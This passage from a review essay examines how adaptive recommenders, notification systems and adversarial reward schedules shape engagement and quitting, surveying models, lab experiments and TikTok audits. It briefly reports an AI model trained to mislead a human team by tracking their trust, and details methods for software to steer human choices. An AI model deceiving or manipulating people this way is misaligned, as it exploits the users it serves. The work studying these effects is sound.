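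But the system responds very differently when a user resists by staying away. If a normally heavy user has not opened Douyin all day, the system becomes more likely to approve a notification as the day goes on, with a peak in the evening. If a light user has been inactive all day, it becomes less likely to approve one by the evening. This difference arises only because heavy users are statistically more likely to respond. A heavy user may have been busy, or she may be trying to get through a day without the app. The system is penalized if she turns off notifications, but her absence only makes it more likely to send her one. Zhang and colleagues do not report how people who were trying to cut down reacted, so the harm remains a plausible guess.

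Notifications can adapt in wording as well as timing. *PushGen* (2025) describes a language model that writes notifications and a second model that picks those most likely to appeal. People clicked on the new texts 14.08 per cent more often than on the ones they replaced. The number of daily users rose by only 0.067 per cent overall, but by 0.196 per cent among moderately active users and 0.176 per cent among less active ones. These two groups include newcomers, people with little interest in the app and anyone who has recently cut down.

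### When a break is good for business

Some platforms let users set reminders to take a break. Saig and Rosenfeld (2022), in *Learning to Suggest Breaks*, asked when an operator that only wants more use should suggest breaks of its own accord. They borrowed equations that ecologists use for predators and prey. A user's rate of use is like a population of foxes, and her interest is like the rabbits they live on:

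change in use = −α × use + β × interest × use × (1 − p)

change in interest = γ × interest × (1 − interest) − δ × interest × use × (1 − p)

Use fades at the rate α (alpha), while good recommendations increase it at the rate β (beta) for as long as she is interested. Interest recovers at the rate γ, and use wears it down at the rate δ (delta). The share of recommendations that the system replaces with a suggested break is p. In the long run, use settles at a steady level, which is highest when:

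p = 1 − 2α/β, or 0 if that is negative

If β is four times α, the system should suggest a break half the time, and long-run use will be a third higher than without breaks. If β is 2.5 times α, it should suggest one a fifth of the time, and use will be about 4 per cent higher. If β is twice α or less, it should never suggest one. Under this formula, the system should therefore suggest the most breaks to the users whom recommendations draw back most strongly, and none to those who are already starting to leave.

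Saig and Rosenfeld tested the method on simulated users based on a million film ratings. Breaks tailored to each user increased long-term use by 5.98 per cent. A fixed rule that called for a break once use passed a well-chosen limit increased it by 5.74 per cent, but a slightly lower limit reduced it. These results depend on the assumption that users take the breaks and that their interest then recovers.

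They argue that long-term engagement and well-being are closely connected. The two probably are connected for a user who is close to burning out, and a break may do her good whatever its purpose. But the method measures a break's success by how much she uses the service afterwards. If she discovered during a break that she was happier without the app, and then used it less, the algorithm would learn to suggest fewer breaks.

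### What the objective and the horizon decide

The woman who skipped two baking videos before bed might get a travel video or a cliffhanger next, depending on what the operator trained the system to do. A system built on the break model might instead suggest that she stop, if a break would lead her to use the app more the following week.

The objective determines which responses count as success, and the horizon determines how far ahead the system counts them. An operator that counts minutes over the next year, rather than only tonight, has a reason to suggest a break and to consider whether a cliffhanger will leave the user tired and annoyed tomorrow. This is the best argument for training on retention, and the gossip and recipes example supports it.

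But a longer horizon also makes losing a user matter more to the operator. If a user who spends two hours a day in an app quits, an operator that looks only at tonight loses at most two hours of her time, while one that looks a year ahead loses 730. The second operator has more reason to offer videos she will still be glad she watched a month later, but also to learn which notification brings her back after she has deleted her shortcut. Which of these works better depends on the user, and better videos may not keep her if she has firmly decided to stop.

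To make a recommender help a user stop when she wants to, the operator has to change what it rewards, because lengthening the horizon doesn't add a reward for this. For instance, it could ask her in the evening when she wants to finish and count it as a success if she closes the app by then. Bandit algorithms would work just as well with this reward, and the system would learn which videos make it easier for her to leave.

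## What models predict when user and system both learn

In most of the boredom and departure models, only the system learns, while the user follows fixed rules. Real users also learn what to expect from a feed, which changes how they respond to it.

### Rewards that arrive just in time

In this example with invented numbers, a user plays a game that pays either 1 or nothing on each play. She updates her expectation, V, by the prediction-error rule with α = 0.2, so a miss multiplies V by 0.8, and a win multiplies it by 0.8 and then adds 0.2. She starts at V = 1 and quits if V falls below 0.5. The game uses this information to pay only when another miss would make her quit.

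| Play | V before | V if she misses | Result | V after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.800 | Miss | 0.800 |
| 2 | 0.800 | 0.640 | Miss | 0.640 |
| 3 | 0.640 | 0.512 | Miss | 0.512 |
| 4 | 0.512 | 0.410 | Win | 0.610 |
| 5 | 0.610 | 0.488 | Win | 0.688 |
| 6 | 0.688 | 0.550 | Miss | 0.550 |
| 7 | 0.550 | 0.440 | Win | 0.640 |
| 8 | 0.640 | 0.512 | Miss | 0.512 |

After play 8 she is in the same state as after play 3, so the results of plays 4 to 8 repeat forever. The source rewards her on three of every five plays, and she never stops playing.

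She soon quits a source that rewards her at random 60 per cent of the time. Her expectation drifts towards 0.6, and from there a single miss lowers it to 0.48, which is enough to make her quit. Starting from an expectation of V = 1, she lasts about 15 plays on average. The first source rewards her just as often in the long run, but it prevents the runs of misses that would make her quit.

However, timing cannot make her expect more, on average, than she gets. Over each cycle of five plays, the rises and falls in V cancel out, so its average equals the average payment, 0.6. If she quit when V fell below 0.65 instead of 0.5, no timing of payments at a 60 per cent rate could keep her playing for ever.

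A machine with a fixed schedule of win, win, miss, win, miss would keep this user playing just as well. Adaptation matters when users differ. Suppose a second user gets the same results as the first but learns faster, with α = 0.3. The first two misses lower her expectation from 1 to 0.7 and then to 0.49, so she leaves after two plays. A source that tracked her expectation would have given her a win on the second play and then settled at two wins in every three plays.

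No recommender system can observe V, so a real one would have to guess from behaviour when a user was about to leave. The example also makes random rewards look weaker than they are, because it leaves out the persistence that rats and pigeons show after random rewards stop. *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity* gives two standard explanations: animals learn to carry on while frustrated, or they learn that a run of misses often ends in a reward. *Gradual extinction prevents the return of fear* describes a simulated learner that shows the same persistence because it tracks the time since its last reward. However, *Affective–associative two-process theory* (Lowe, Almér and colleagues, 2017) points to conflicting results when the same subject experiences both kinds of reward. Still, a user accustomed to random misses might well sit through a long run of them, while one accustomed to just-in-time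 wins, who never misses twice in a row, might leave sooner if the wins stopped.

A platform can also keep a fully rational user waiting while giving her almost no net benefit. In *Engagement Maximization*, Hébert and Zhong (2022) consider a user who needs information to choose between two actions. The right choice is worth 1, the wrong one −1, and waiting reduces her payoff by 2 per unit of time. If she could design the feed herself, she would choose a tip that is right 73 per cent of the time, for a net benefit of 0.24. A platform that profits from her attention can instead offer a tip that is right 92 per cent of the time but takes 3.6 times as long to arrive. Her net benefit falls to 0.02, but she still waits, because guessing immediately has an expected payoff of 0. The platform's best strategy reduces her net benefit to exactly 0.

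This result holds only if the platform can shape the flow of information however it likes. Hébert and Zhong show that a user can keep some of the benefit if the platform's options are limited. The user in their model can stop whenever she wants and is no worse off for staying, so she is not dependent. A user can therefore have long sessions that bring no benefit without losing control.

### Simulated users with habits and plans

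Bolis, Livella and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Benefits and Risks*, simulated users who choose partly by habit and partly by planning. The habit part learns from the rewards that each action has brought before. The planning part learns where actions lead and looks ahead. The user combines the two:

value of an action = β × planned value + (1 − β) × habitual value

Suppose habit gives scrolling 8 points and sleep 5, while planning gives scrolling 3 and sleep 7. If planning has a weight β of 0.3 and habit has the remaining 0.7, scrolling scores 6.5 and sleep 5.6, so the user scrolls. If β rises to 0.6, sleep scores 6.2 and scrolling 5, so the user sleeps.

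The recommender was a bandit algorithm that chose between four kinds of content and gave more weight to recent responses. Users could be in a healthy or neutral state, in contact with the recommender, or suffering the after-effects of overuse. The researchers ran 900 simulations for each combination of settings. More users found the best long-term behaviour when they relied more on planning. The recommender learned which content users found most rewarding, and this could draw them into heavy use. Far more users became "addicted" when the researchers hid the healthy state from them, so they could not plan to reach it. But the researchers counted users as addicted whenever they did not follow the best possible policy, which could include users who were just slow to learn.

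In *Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives*, Livella, Bolis and colleagues (2026) simulated users who could drift from brief into prolonged use. Only prolonged use did serious damage. They ran 200 simulations of 100,000 steps for each type of user and classified behaviour in each block of 200 steps as healthy, addicted, balanced or uncertain. Most content was addictive in one population, most was not addictive in another, and a third had a mix.

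The baseline recommender had two modules, both of which maximised engagement. Under this system, most users in the first population became addicted, while those in the second gradually left the platform. Few users in either population settled into balanced use.

The researchers then replaced one of the modules with PutOut, which scored +1 when a user avoided content and −1 when she used it for too long. The remaining engagement module, PutIn, scored +1 when she accepted a recommendation and −1 when she rejected it. The change reduced addiction, but many users eventually stopped using the platform altogether, which is unsurprising because PutOut scored for any avoidance. The results became more stable when PutIn learned more slowly, because PutOut then had time to discourage long sessions.

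In the final version, called the paired recommender, both modules learned from every interaction, including those the other module had handled. Balanced use became more stable, and addiction fell substantially in all the populations. The design also worked with 16 kinds of content instead of four. According to Livella and colleagues, it did this without sacrificing engagement, though they give no figures for either effect.

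These simulations support the idea that an operator can reduce overuse by changing what a recommender optimizes for. They provide much less evidence about whether adaptation causes overuse, because the baseline also adapted to its users and there was no fixed feed for comparison. The researchers also set in advance how addictive the content would be for each population. The best hint about adaptation is that a slower engagement module did less damage, but only in a system where another module counteracted it.

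### Watching more than one wants

In the satiation models, a user leaves as soon as the next video isn't worth her time. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, drop this assumption and split the user into two decision-makers. System 1 is impulsive. After each item, with probability p, it moves on to the next before she considers stopping. System 2 looks ahead, decides whether to open the app and can end the session whenever System 1 is inactive.

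Kleinberg and colleagues call p the "moreishness" of the content, as with crisps that are hard to stop eating. After each item there is also a probability q that System 2 still wants more. While it does, each item is worth v to her. Her time is worth W per item if she spends it on something else. On average:

session length = 1 / (1 − q) + p / (1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W) / (1 − q) − W × p / (1 − p)

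The first term in each line covers the items she wants. The second covers those she watches after she has had enough, which take up her time and give her nothing. Suppose that v is 3, W is 1 and q is 0.8, so that she wants five videos:

| Moreishness (p) | Unwanted videos | Session length | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 14 | 1 |
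| 0.92 | 11.5 if she came | 0 | 0 (she stays away) |

An operator that kept raising moreishness would see sessions grow longer until the user suddenly quit. If the content is otherwise unchanged, the level of moreishness that makes sessions longest leaves the user with no net benefit.

Session length alone is not enough to detect the problem. A ten-video session gives her a benefit of 20 if she wanted all ten videos, but a benefit of 5 if she wanted only five of them.

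Kleinberg and colleagues prove that maximising engagement can harm users in only two ways. The content that keeps users longest may be more moreish than the content that is best for them. Or it may hold their interest for longer but give them less value per item, like a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough. If no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable, maximising engagement does users little harm.

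Some moreishness can be good for users if it comes with better content. If v rose steadily from 3 to 4 as p went from 0 to 1, the user's net benefit would be highest, at 11.5, when p was about 0.55. Engagement would peak when p was about 0.94, where she would watch almost 20 videos for no net benefit.

The operator in this model wants to make its users happy and fails only because it mistakes what they do for what they want, so harm does not require bad intentions. But the content is drawn at random from a fixed mix, and Kleinberg and colleagues leave feeds that update during use to future work.

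A small extension suggests what such updating could add. Suppose that very moreish videos are worth only 2 points each, and ordinary ones 3. A feed that showed only moreish videos would give the user a benefit of 5 from the five she wants, so it could add at most five unwanted ones before she stopped coming. A feed that showed ordinary videos and switched to moreish ones just before her interest ran out would give her a benefit of 9, so it could add nine. The system would have to predict when to switch, but the user would tolerate a longer session because the early videos were better.

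The model explains why a user regrets an evening on an app better than it explains dependence. In the model, System 2 always controls whether she opens the app and correctly predicts how the visit will go, so she never returns to an app that does her more harm than good.

Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues object in *System-2 Recommenders* that real users do not face an all-or-nothing choice between coming and quitting. In their model, each session makes another visit more likely through an impulsive pull, which fades quickly, and through the effect of having found something useful, which lasts longer. They prove that, under certain conditions, a system can use the timing of return visits to tell the two effects apart. In tests on synthetic data, users benefited much more from recommendations chosen for their estimated usefulness than from those chosen to maximise engagement.

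This is a clever way to learn from return visits, but it depends on impulsive urges fading quickly. Drug cravings can last months, and the system would count a similar craving for videos as lasting usefulness. Agarwal and colleagues say they do not model long-term addictive behaviour.

### Can a user train the feed?

A user can also use a feed's adaptation to her advantage. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, describes someone who wants calm music while she works but also loves a singer whose songs distract her. She can refuse a song by the singer, but if she starts one, how long she listens depends on impulse. The system recommends songs to maximise listening time and infers from her refusals what kind of user she is.

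Refusing costs her some enjoyment now in exchange for calmer music later. If enough users share her tastes, she may be able to steer the system by refusing only some of the songs. But if the system strongly favours the singer because most users want those songs, she will refuse them only if she looks far enough ahead:

steps ahead > value of calm music / (value of calm music − value of the singer's songs)

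If a user values calm music at 10 and a singer's songs at 8, she has to look more than five steps ahead to gain by refusing the songs. If she values the songs at 9, she has to look more than ten. A user who looks less far ahead accepts whatever the system recommends and gets more of the singer's songs.

A button for showing disinterest makes this easier. If she loses 1 point by pressing it and the singer's songs hold her for twice as long as calm music, the threshold falls from 5 steps to 3.5. If the source ignored her behaviour, she would have no reason to refuse anything for the sake of later recommendations. However, the model assumes that the user knows what each kind of music is worth to her, that the system starts with an accurate description of how each type of user behaves, and that the system acts on her button presses.

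### A cycle of narrowing

Ge and colleagues propose a slower process in which the feed and the user change each other. They call it the Reinforcement–Narrowing–Shift framework and illustrate it with a hypothetical user who opens a video app to find cooking tutorials. At first she gets a mixture of recipes, travel, humour and news. She often finishes and rewatches visually intense cooking clips late at night, so the system shows her more of them (reinforcement). Her feed becomes less varied (narrowing). She begins to open the app automatically at bedtime, misjudges how long she has been watching and relies on it when she is tired or stressed (shift). These changes lead to more use, which narrows the feed further.

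The recommended videos can narrow in topic, emotional tone, the mental effort they require and the time between natural stopping points. Ge and colleagues suggest that this narrowing could change the user in three ways. Predictable videos are easy to follow, so she may pay less attention to how long she has been watching. She may get used to a certain emotional intensity and want more. Cues such as boredom or bedtime may start to trigger use without her deciding to watch.

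The framework has no equations, but it yields nine testable propositions. Repeated use should narrow the feed when the system mostly repeats what has worked before, and adding random variety should weaken or reverse this narrowing. Cue-triggered use should widen the gap between when a user means to stop and when she does. A narrowing feed should strengthen cravings, especially in people with weak self-control, and should predict later problems even after researchers account for earlier vulnerability and total viewing time. The remaining propositions cover easy viewing, emotional intensity, errors in judging time, and differences between platforms and cultures.

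To test them, Ge and colleagues recommend following people's feeds and symptoms over time, running experiments that change the feed, and repeating the same measurements across platforms and cultures. They do not assume that personalisation always narrows what people see. In a year-long study they cite, new users' viewing on a large short-video platform became more uniform, but more accurate personalisation did not necessarily make this worse.

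The order of cause and effect in the cycle is still untested. Someone already losing control might watch the same kind of video every night and so narrow her own feed. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that adaptation, novelty and video quality overlap. This makes even a randomised change in variety hard to interpret, because the added videos may be newer or duller than the ones they replace.

Narrowing is also a different hypothesis from adaptation to resistance. A feed that detected boredom might become more varied, as in the satiation example, where rotating between three kinds of video kept the user watching longer.

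### How assumptions about the user shape the results

Xu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling and Simulating Short-Video Addiction Behaviors via Economic Addiction Theory*, come to the opposite conclusion about variety. They fitted an economic model of addiction to viewing records, including about a million interactions from 10,000 volunteers. They scored how much someone likes a video by adding the predicted chance of a click to the share of the video watched. If this score tended to rise with earlier viewing in the same session, they counted the rise as addiction. In the volunteers' data, this "addiction phase" lasted an average of 6.7 minutes.

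They then trained a language model to imitate these users and simulated feeds that ranked less popular categories higher. The addiction phase shrank to about 2.3 minutes, and the measure of addiction became negative. But the formula that defined addiction was also used as the training reward for the simulated users and as the measure of the result. The formula doesn't include harm or failed attempts to stop, so a person who gets more interested during the first few minutes of a good session would meet the definition.

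Xu and colleagues conclude that similar videos prolong viewing, and they recommend more varied feeds for teenagers who need protection. They also call similarity a main cause of fatigue, and suggest that platforms could use their simulator to keep adults coming back without tiring them. Variety could shorten one session and still increase use over several months, but the simulations cover too short a period to test this.

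Other models define addictive services as harmful. *Addictive Platforms* assumes that a more addictive service gives people less benefit from joining but more reason to spend additional time on it. It shows that competition for scarce attention can make platforms more addictive, and that limits on use may help consumers. These conclusions are useful to anyone who accepts the assumption, but they are not evidence that the assumption is true.

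Models can show that a mechanism is possible and what it would require. The just-in-time example works only if the user quits after a short run of disappointments, and the model by Kleinberg and colleagues works only if the user sometimes continues without deciding to. Researchers could check both assumptions on real people without access to a platform's algorithm. Simulations can also isolate adaptation more cleanly than most studies of people. A researcher could record everything a learning recommender shows one simulated user and replay it to a second user with the same settings but different random choices. The second user would be a yoked control, whose behaviour has no effect on what she is shown. If yoked users became addicted as often as the original users, the simulated harm would come from the content rather than from the adaptation. Neither Bolis and colleagues nor Livella and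 colleagues report such a comparison.

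## Laboratory experiments with reward schedules that learn

Psychologists adjusted rewards to individual subjects long before recommender systems existed, first by hand and then with simple formulas. In recent experiments, software has adjusted the rewards and learned to steer people towards choices that a researcher picked in advance.

### Shaping and percentile schedules

A pigeon may take a long time to turn in a full circle by chance, so a trainer who wants it to do this starts by rewarding a slight turn. Once the pigeon does that reliably, she requires a quarter turn for the reward, then a half turn. Psychologists call this shaping. *Empirically validating a computational model of automatic behavior shaping* (2025) describes it as rewarding successive approximations to a target, with a threshold for reward that narrows over time.

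The trainer has to judge when to raise the standard. If she raises it too far, the rewards dry up and the pigeon may stop trying. Percentile schedules replace her judgement with a rule, and Galbicka (1994), in *Shaping in the 21st century*, recommended them as a way to make training more consistent while keeping it sensitive to what each individual can already do. The rule ranks the subject's last m responses from worst to best and rewards the next response only if it beats the one in place k:

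chance of reward = 1 − k / (m + 1)

Suppose a teacher praises a pupil for working without a break, and his last nine spells of work lasted 10, 12, 15, 18, 20, 25, 30, 40 and 60 seconds. If k is 6, his next spell has to last longer than the sixth shortest of these, which is 25 seconds. His chance of praise is 1 − 6/10, or 40 per cent, as long as his spells vary randomly around a steady level. If he improves, the standard rises. If he gets bored and manages only about ten seconds at a time, the standard falls until he again earns praise about 40 per cent of the time.

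Unlike the progressive-ratio schedules in the cocaine experiments, a percentile schedule is an adaptive source, because it makes the reward easier to get when effort flags. Athens, Vollmer and St Peter Pipkin (2007), in *Shaping academic task engagement with percentile schedules*, tried the method with four students and found that it worked best when the formula used the last 20 observations. With far fewer, one unusually good or bad spell can move the standard a long way.

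Shaping can also help people quit. In *Study protocol*, the plan for a healthy-lifestyle trial among people with severe mental disorders, therapists measure the carbon monoxide in smokers' breath every week. Smokers earn certificates, cash and vouchers for each successive reduction as well as for complete abstinence. This reward adapts to the smoker too, but the therapists have chosen quitting as the target.

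### The yoked control

Researchers can test whether the link between behaviour and reward matters by pairing subjects and randomly assigning the members of each pair to two roles. One gets a reward for making a certain response. The other, the yoked control, gets the same reward whenever its partner does, regardless of its own behaviour. Only the link differs between the two groups, so any consistent difference in their results must come from it.

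Looser forms of yoking match only the rate of reward. In *A re-examination of responding on ratio and regulated-probability interval schedules*, each response by one group had a 1-in-20 chance of reward. A second group earned rewards at a matching rate, but on a schedule that made a reward available after some time had passed. The first group responded faster, which shows that the rule that produces the rewards can change behaviour even when the rates of reward match. On a time-based schedule, a response is more likely to be rewarded after a long pause, so the schedule reinforces pausing.

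A researcher could replay one person's video feed to another, as with simulated users. Both people would then see the same videos, whereas switching off personalisation would change which videos are shown.

A replayed feed suits the first person's tastes, so a second person may leave early because she dislikes the videos. Animal researchers can avoid this problem by yoking a subject to itself. In *Brain Architecture of Punishment Learning* (2026), eight mice pressed a lever for food and got a foot shock on every eighth press. The researchers recorded the timing of each mouse's shocks and replayed them to the same mouse while it used another lever, so that the shocks no longer depended on its pressing. People would probably not want to watch the same videos twice, but a researcher could build a feed from what a user had liked up to the previous day and freeze it for the evening. The feed would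 match her tastes but would not adjust when she started to wind down.

### An adversary that practised on imitation people

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, built software that learns to exploit the way people learn. Using data from people playing simple games under ordinary conditions, they trained a recurrent neural network, which keeps a running memory of earlier events, to predict each player's next move. They then used reinforcement learning to train a second program, the adversary, which tried many ways of running the game and learned which ones served its goal. The adversary practised on the network's simulation of a human player because training on real people would have taken far too many games.

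The adversary then played with new people, who were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. In the choice task and the trust game, the imitation network tracked each player's moves, and the adversary based its next move on the network's internal state. Players were paid 40 cents each and could earn more in these two games, one cent at a time.

| Task and goal | People imitated | New people tested | Limit on the adversary | Comparison | Result |
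|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice: favour one option | 484 | 157 | Exactly 25 rewards on each option | Equal choice, 50% | Players chose the target on 70% of trials, on average |
| Response inhibition: cause errors | 770 | 139 | 90% "go" signals | Random order | 11.7 errors, against 9.5 |
| Trust game: maximise own profit | 232 | 209 | Five possible repayments, from 0 to 100% | Random repayments | Higher profit |
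| Trust game: equalise earnings | 232 | 155 | The same five repayments | Random repayments | Smaller gap in earnings |

In the choice task, a player chose a left or right square 100 times and each time saw either a smiley face, worth a cent, or a sad one. Before each choice, the adversary set whether the left square, the right square, both or neither would pay. It had to place 25 rewards on each side over the session, so it couldn't draw players to the target side simply by rewarding that side more often.

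Simulated games show how the adversary still won. It first rewarded the target side repeatedly. Once the player consistently chose that side, the adversary rewarded it less often, which saved rewards for later and hardly affected the player's choices. Meanwhile, it used up the other side's rewards unseen by placing them on trials when the player was very likely to choose the target. If a player switched to the other side, the adversary briefly rewarded the target more often. Some simulated players tended to return to the target after one unrewarded try elsewhere, and for them the adversary placed a reward on the other side just after they had left.

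Suppose a player chooses the target 70 times and the other side 30 times. If rewards were placed at random, both sides would reward her about a quarter of the time. Suppose instead that the adversary places 22 of the target's 25 rewards on trials when she picks the target, but only 5 of the other side's 25 on trials when she picks that side. She then wins on 31 per cent of her target choices and 17 per cent of the rest. Her preference for the target is reasonable given the results she has seen, which the adversary controlled.

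The method depends on a good model of the player. Dezfouli and colleagues also trained an adversary against Q-learning, a standard method that applies the prediction-error rule to each option and favours the one with the higher value. That adversary got Q-learners to choose the target 73.4 per cent of the time. But it got the imitation of human players to choose the target only 58.1 per cent of the time, and the adversary trained for humans got Q-learners to choose it only 55.2 per cent of the time, according to their supplement.

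Dezfouli and colleagues had no control group and compared the 70 per cent figure with the 50 per cent one might expect when both sides hold equal rewards. The gap is far too large to be due to chance, but a well-designed fixed schedule can also push people well above 50 per cent, so the result does not show how much adaptation added.

The second task did have a control group, but its adversary did not adapt. Over 350 trials, players had to press the space bar when they saw a common "go" signal, such as an orange circle, and hold back when they saw a rare "no-go" signal, such as a blue triangle. The adversary chose the order of the signals without information about the player's performance, so it was a fixed source by the definitions used for slot machines and feeds, although software had designed it. It placed more no-go signals towards the end, when people make more mistakes, but spread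 them out enough to keep players from becoming alert to them. Errors rose by about 23 per cent, even though the adversary relied only on general patterns in when people make mistakes.

### Winning trust and spending it

The trust game lasts ten rounds. In each round, an investor gets 20 units and can send any part of them to a trustee. The experimenter triples this amount, and the trustee decides how much to send back. If the investor sends 10 units, the trustee receives 30. Returning 75 per cent of that would leave the investor with 32.5 units and the trustee with 7.5, while returning nothing would leave the investor with 10 and the trustee with 30.

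Human players were the investors, and the adversary was the trustee. When its goal was profit, the adversary made generous repayments in the early rounds, cut them sharply once players trusted it and repaid nothing in the last round. If a player began by investing very little, the adversary returned up to 75 per cent to encourage larger investments. It earned significantly more than a trustee that repaid at random.

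When Dezfouli and colleagues trained the same software to equalise earnings, it also built trust early, but then returned roughly enough to leave both sides with equal earnings. Its goal was different because the researchers had changed what it was rewarded for, as was also the case with the simulated recommender that scored points when users avoided content.

More recently, in *Learning to Lie*, Musaffar and colleagues (2026) tested an AI assistant that worked with a team of people and learned how their trust in each other and in the assistant changed, so that it could mislead them. One version learned from data, and another, which used a model based on cognitive psychology, did almost as well. These two experiments involve trust, as does a feed that opens with its best videos, but nobody in either experiment was losing control of a habit.

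### A competition to steer choices

The choice task came from a competition that Dan and Loewenstein (2019) announced in *From choice architecture to choice engineering*. They invited researchers to design reward schedules that would push people towards one of two options over 100 choices, again with exactly 25 rewards on each option. Entrants could submit a static schedule, which fixed the position of every reward in advance, or a dynamic one, which placed each reward based on the player's earlier choices and results. There are about 6 × 10^46 possible static schedules, so nobody could search them all.

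Dan and Loewenstein first tried the idea on simulated Q-learners:

| Schedule | Q-learner's choices of the target |
|---|---|
| Simple: target rewards first, the others last | 55% |
| Static, designed for a Q-learner | 64% |
| Dynamic, designed for a Q-learner | 70% |
| Static, designed for a different kind of learner | 53% |
| Dynamic, designed for a different kind of learner | 52% |

The researchers designed both of the better schedules for the same learner, so comparing them gives a fairly clean estimate of what adaptation can add. The dynamic schedule gains six percentage points by reacting to each simulated player's choices, but adaptation gains nothing when the model of the player is wrong.

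In the real competition, 3,521 people each faced one schedule. The winning schedule was dynamic, and Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025) report in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* that the 262 people who faced either of that schedule's two nearly identical versions chose the target 69.8 per cent of the time.

The algorithm at first rewarded every second click on the target, then every third, fourth and fifth, and made rewards more frequent again towards the end. If a player tried the other option, the pattern paused until the player had gone back to the target. After ten clicks in a row without a reward, the algorithm switched to an easier version of the pattern. It put the other option's rewards on the same trials as target rewards, where a player following the pattern would miss them, and left any remaining ones until the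 end.

This schedule beat its rivals with rewards that players could predict, although people often say that unpredictable rewards keep gamblers playing. The designers got the idea when colleagues testing their static schedules kept saying they had worked out the logic. But the schedule also hid rewards, much as Dezfouli's adversary did, which gave players an ordinary reason to prefer the target. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether players liked the predictability itself, a feeling of control or the lower risk.

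Following the pattern slightly reduced players' winnings. Those who divided their choices fairly evenly won 28 rewards on average, while the others won 24.6, a difference worth 3.4 cents.

*Behind RaCaS*, the winning team's account, reports that their best static schedule scored about 64 per cent, which would put the winner's gain at roughly six points, as in the simulation. In the formal comparison, one version of the winner led the top static schedule by 3 to 8 points and the other by 2 to 7. But adaptation may not explain the whole lead, because the static and dynamic entries differed in more than their ability to react. The team's static schedules clustered the target's rewards at the start, while the dynamic algorithm offered a pattern to follow, which a static schedule could also have done.

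The static track had a different winner, a schedule based on CATIE, a model that combines past averages, trends, inertia and exploration. Hebrew University's *Beyond intuition* (2025) presents this as a victory for mathematical models over psychological intuition. That reading is generous, because the best dynamic algorithm came from intuition, as did a static schedule that scored lower than CATIE's by a margin that was not statistically significant.

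### What a run of losses does to the player

*Attractor Inversion* (George, Iyer and colleagues, 2026), presented at a workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML, examines how such schedules change the way people respond to results. The researchers fitted neural networks with only four internal units to players' behaviour in the choice and go/no-go tasks. Networks this small are simple enough to inspect. A researcher can feed one the same event repeatedly, such as choosing one option and getting nothing, and see where its preference settles, which is called a fixed point.

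The fixed point for one option without reward was −0.24 under ordinary schedules and 1.11 under adversarial ones. If these scores are log-odds, the probability of choosing that option rises from 44 to 75 per cent. Assuming that the adversary favoured this option, players gradually left it after repeated losses under ordinary schedules but stayed with it under adversarial ones. That would resemble the persistence of rats and pigeons after random rewards, and it is the most interesting result here for anyone concerned with quitting.

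One abstract of the work describes a change in the "entire attractor landscape", but the numbers better fit the narrower description that George and colleagues give in another. They say that the responses to missing rewards shifted significantly in the choice task, but the responses to rewards did not (p = 0.396).

They also report that 36 per cent of people resisted the manipulation, and that a person's baseline fixed point predicted how susceptible they were, with a correlation of −0.60. But if susceptibility means the change from baseline, part of the correlation is automatic, because someone who starts lower has further to go to reach the same end point.

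George and colleagues propose to audit real systems in the same way, by fitting a small network to each user's records and flagging anyone whose fixed point drifts outside the normal range. But real users' tastes also change for ordinary reasons, and someone would have to define the normal range. The audit also could not tell whether a source was adapting to the user, since the go/no-go responses shifted too, and in Dezfouli and colleagues' version of that task the adversary never reacted to the player.

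### A missing control and a missing exit

None of these experiments with people had a yoked control, although one would have been easy to add. In the choice task, researchers could save the list of trials on which each option would have given one player a reward, then use the same list for the next player. The second player's choices would still decide which rewards she collected, but the schedule would reflect the first player's departures from the target option, not hers. If she favoured the target just as strongly, the effect would be due to the schedule's design rather than its adaptation to the player. The size of the winning schedule's effect implies that players' scores had a standard deviation of about 17 points. With that variation, about 135 people in each group would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a six-point difference. Paying them at the competition's rates would cost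 less than $200.

Even with a yoked control, the experiment would not show how adaptive rewards affect quitting, because both options were part of the same game. Switching from the left square to the right one is more like skipping a video than closing the app. Players had agreed to make 100 choices, which takes minutes, for a small payment, and they had no history of craving or withdrawal that the task could have triggered. Nobody was trying to quit, and the researchers measured choices, errors and earnings, not dependence.

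An experiment on quitting would need a third button that ended the session and paid the player for the time saved. Some players would decide beforehand when to stop. The researchers could then compare how far past that time they played with a schedule that adapted to them and with a replay of one that had adapted to someone else. They could also invite them back a week later to see who returned after saying they would not.

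## What a feed does when a user rejects its content

A TikTok user can reject a video by swiping past it, or by holding her finger on the screen and pressing "Not Interested." Outside researchers cannot read TikTok's code, but they can open accounts and record which videos the app recommends after each kind of rejection.

### How an audit with automated accounts works

Researchers call this kind of test an audit and call the accounts sock puppets. A program controls each account by following a script. One account might watch every cooking video to the end and skip everything else, while another skips everything. If the two accounts were otherwise alike and the first then gets more cooking videos than the second, the watching probably caused the difference.

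Chance makes it hard to test how a feed responds to a user's behaviour. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues, 2025) reports that when two accounts behaved identically at the same time, the hashtags on the videos they were shown overlapped by only 10 per cent on average. Rejection is even harder to test, because an account must have an interest before it can reject it, and two accounts that develop the same interest separately will see different videos along the way.

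Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, got round this by cloning accounts. The TikTok app reports to the company's servers which videos an account has watched or skipped. The researchers recorded these reports from one account and sent copies on behalf of new accounts, so TikTok's servers registered the same viewing history for them. To check that this worked, they made four clones of an account that had watched cooking videos and requested the next 200 recommendations for each. The clones got about as many cooking videos as the original, and far more than three accounts with no history.

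Cloning is almost the reverse of a yoked control, because cloned accounts start with the same history and can then get different rewards if they behave differently.

An audit like this can show what makes TikTok recommend more or less of a topic, but not how many people are stuck with videos they dislike. Kaplan and colleagues' accounts never liked, shared or commented on anything, and never replaced the old interest with a new one. They also rejected every video they recognised as on the topic, which few people would have the patience to do.

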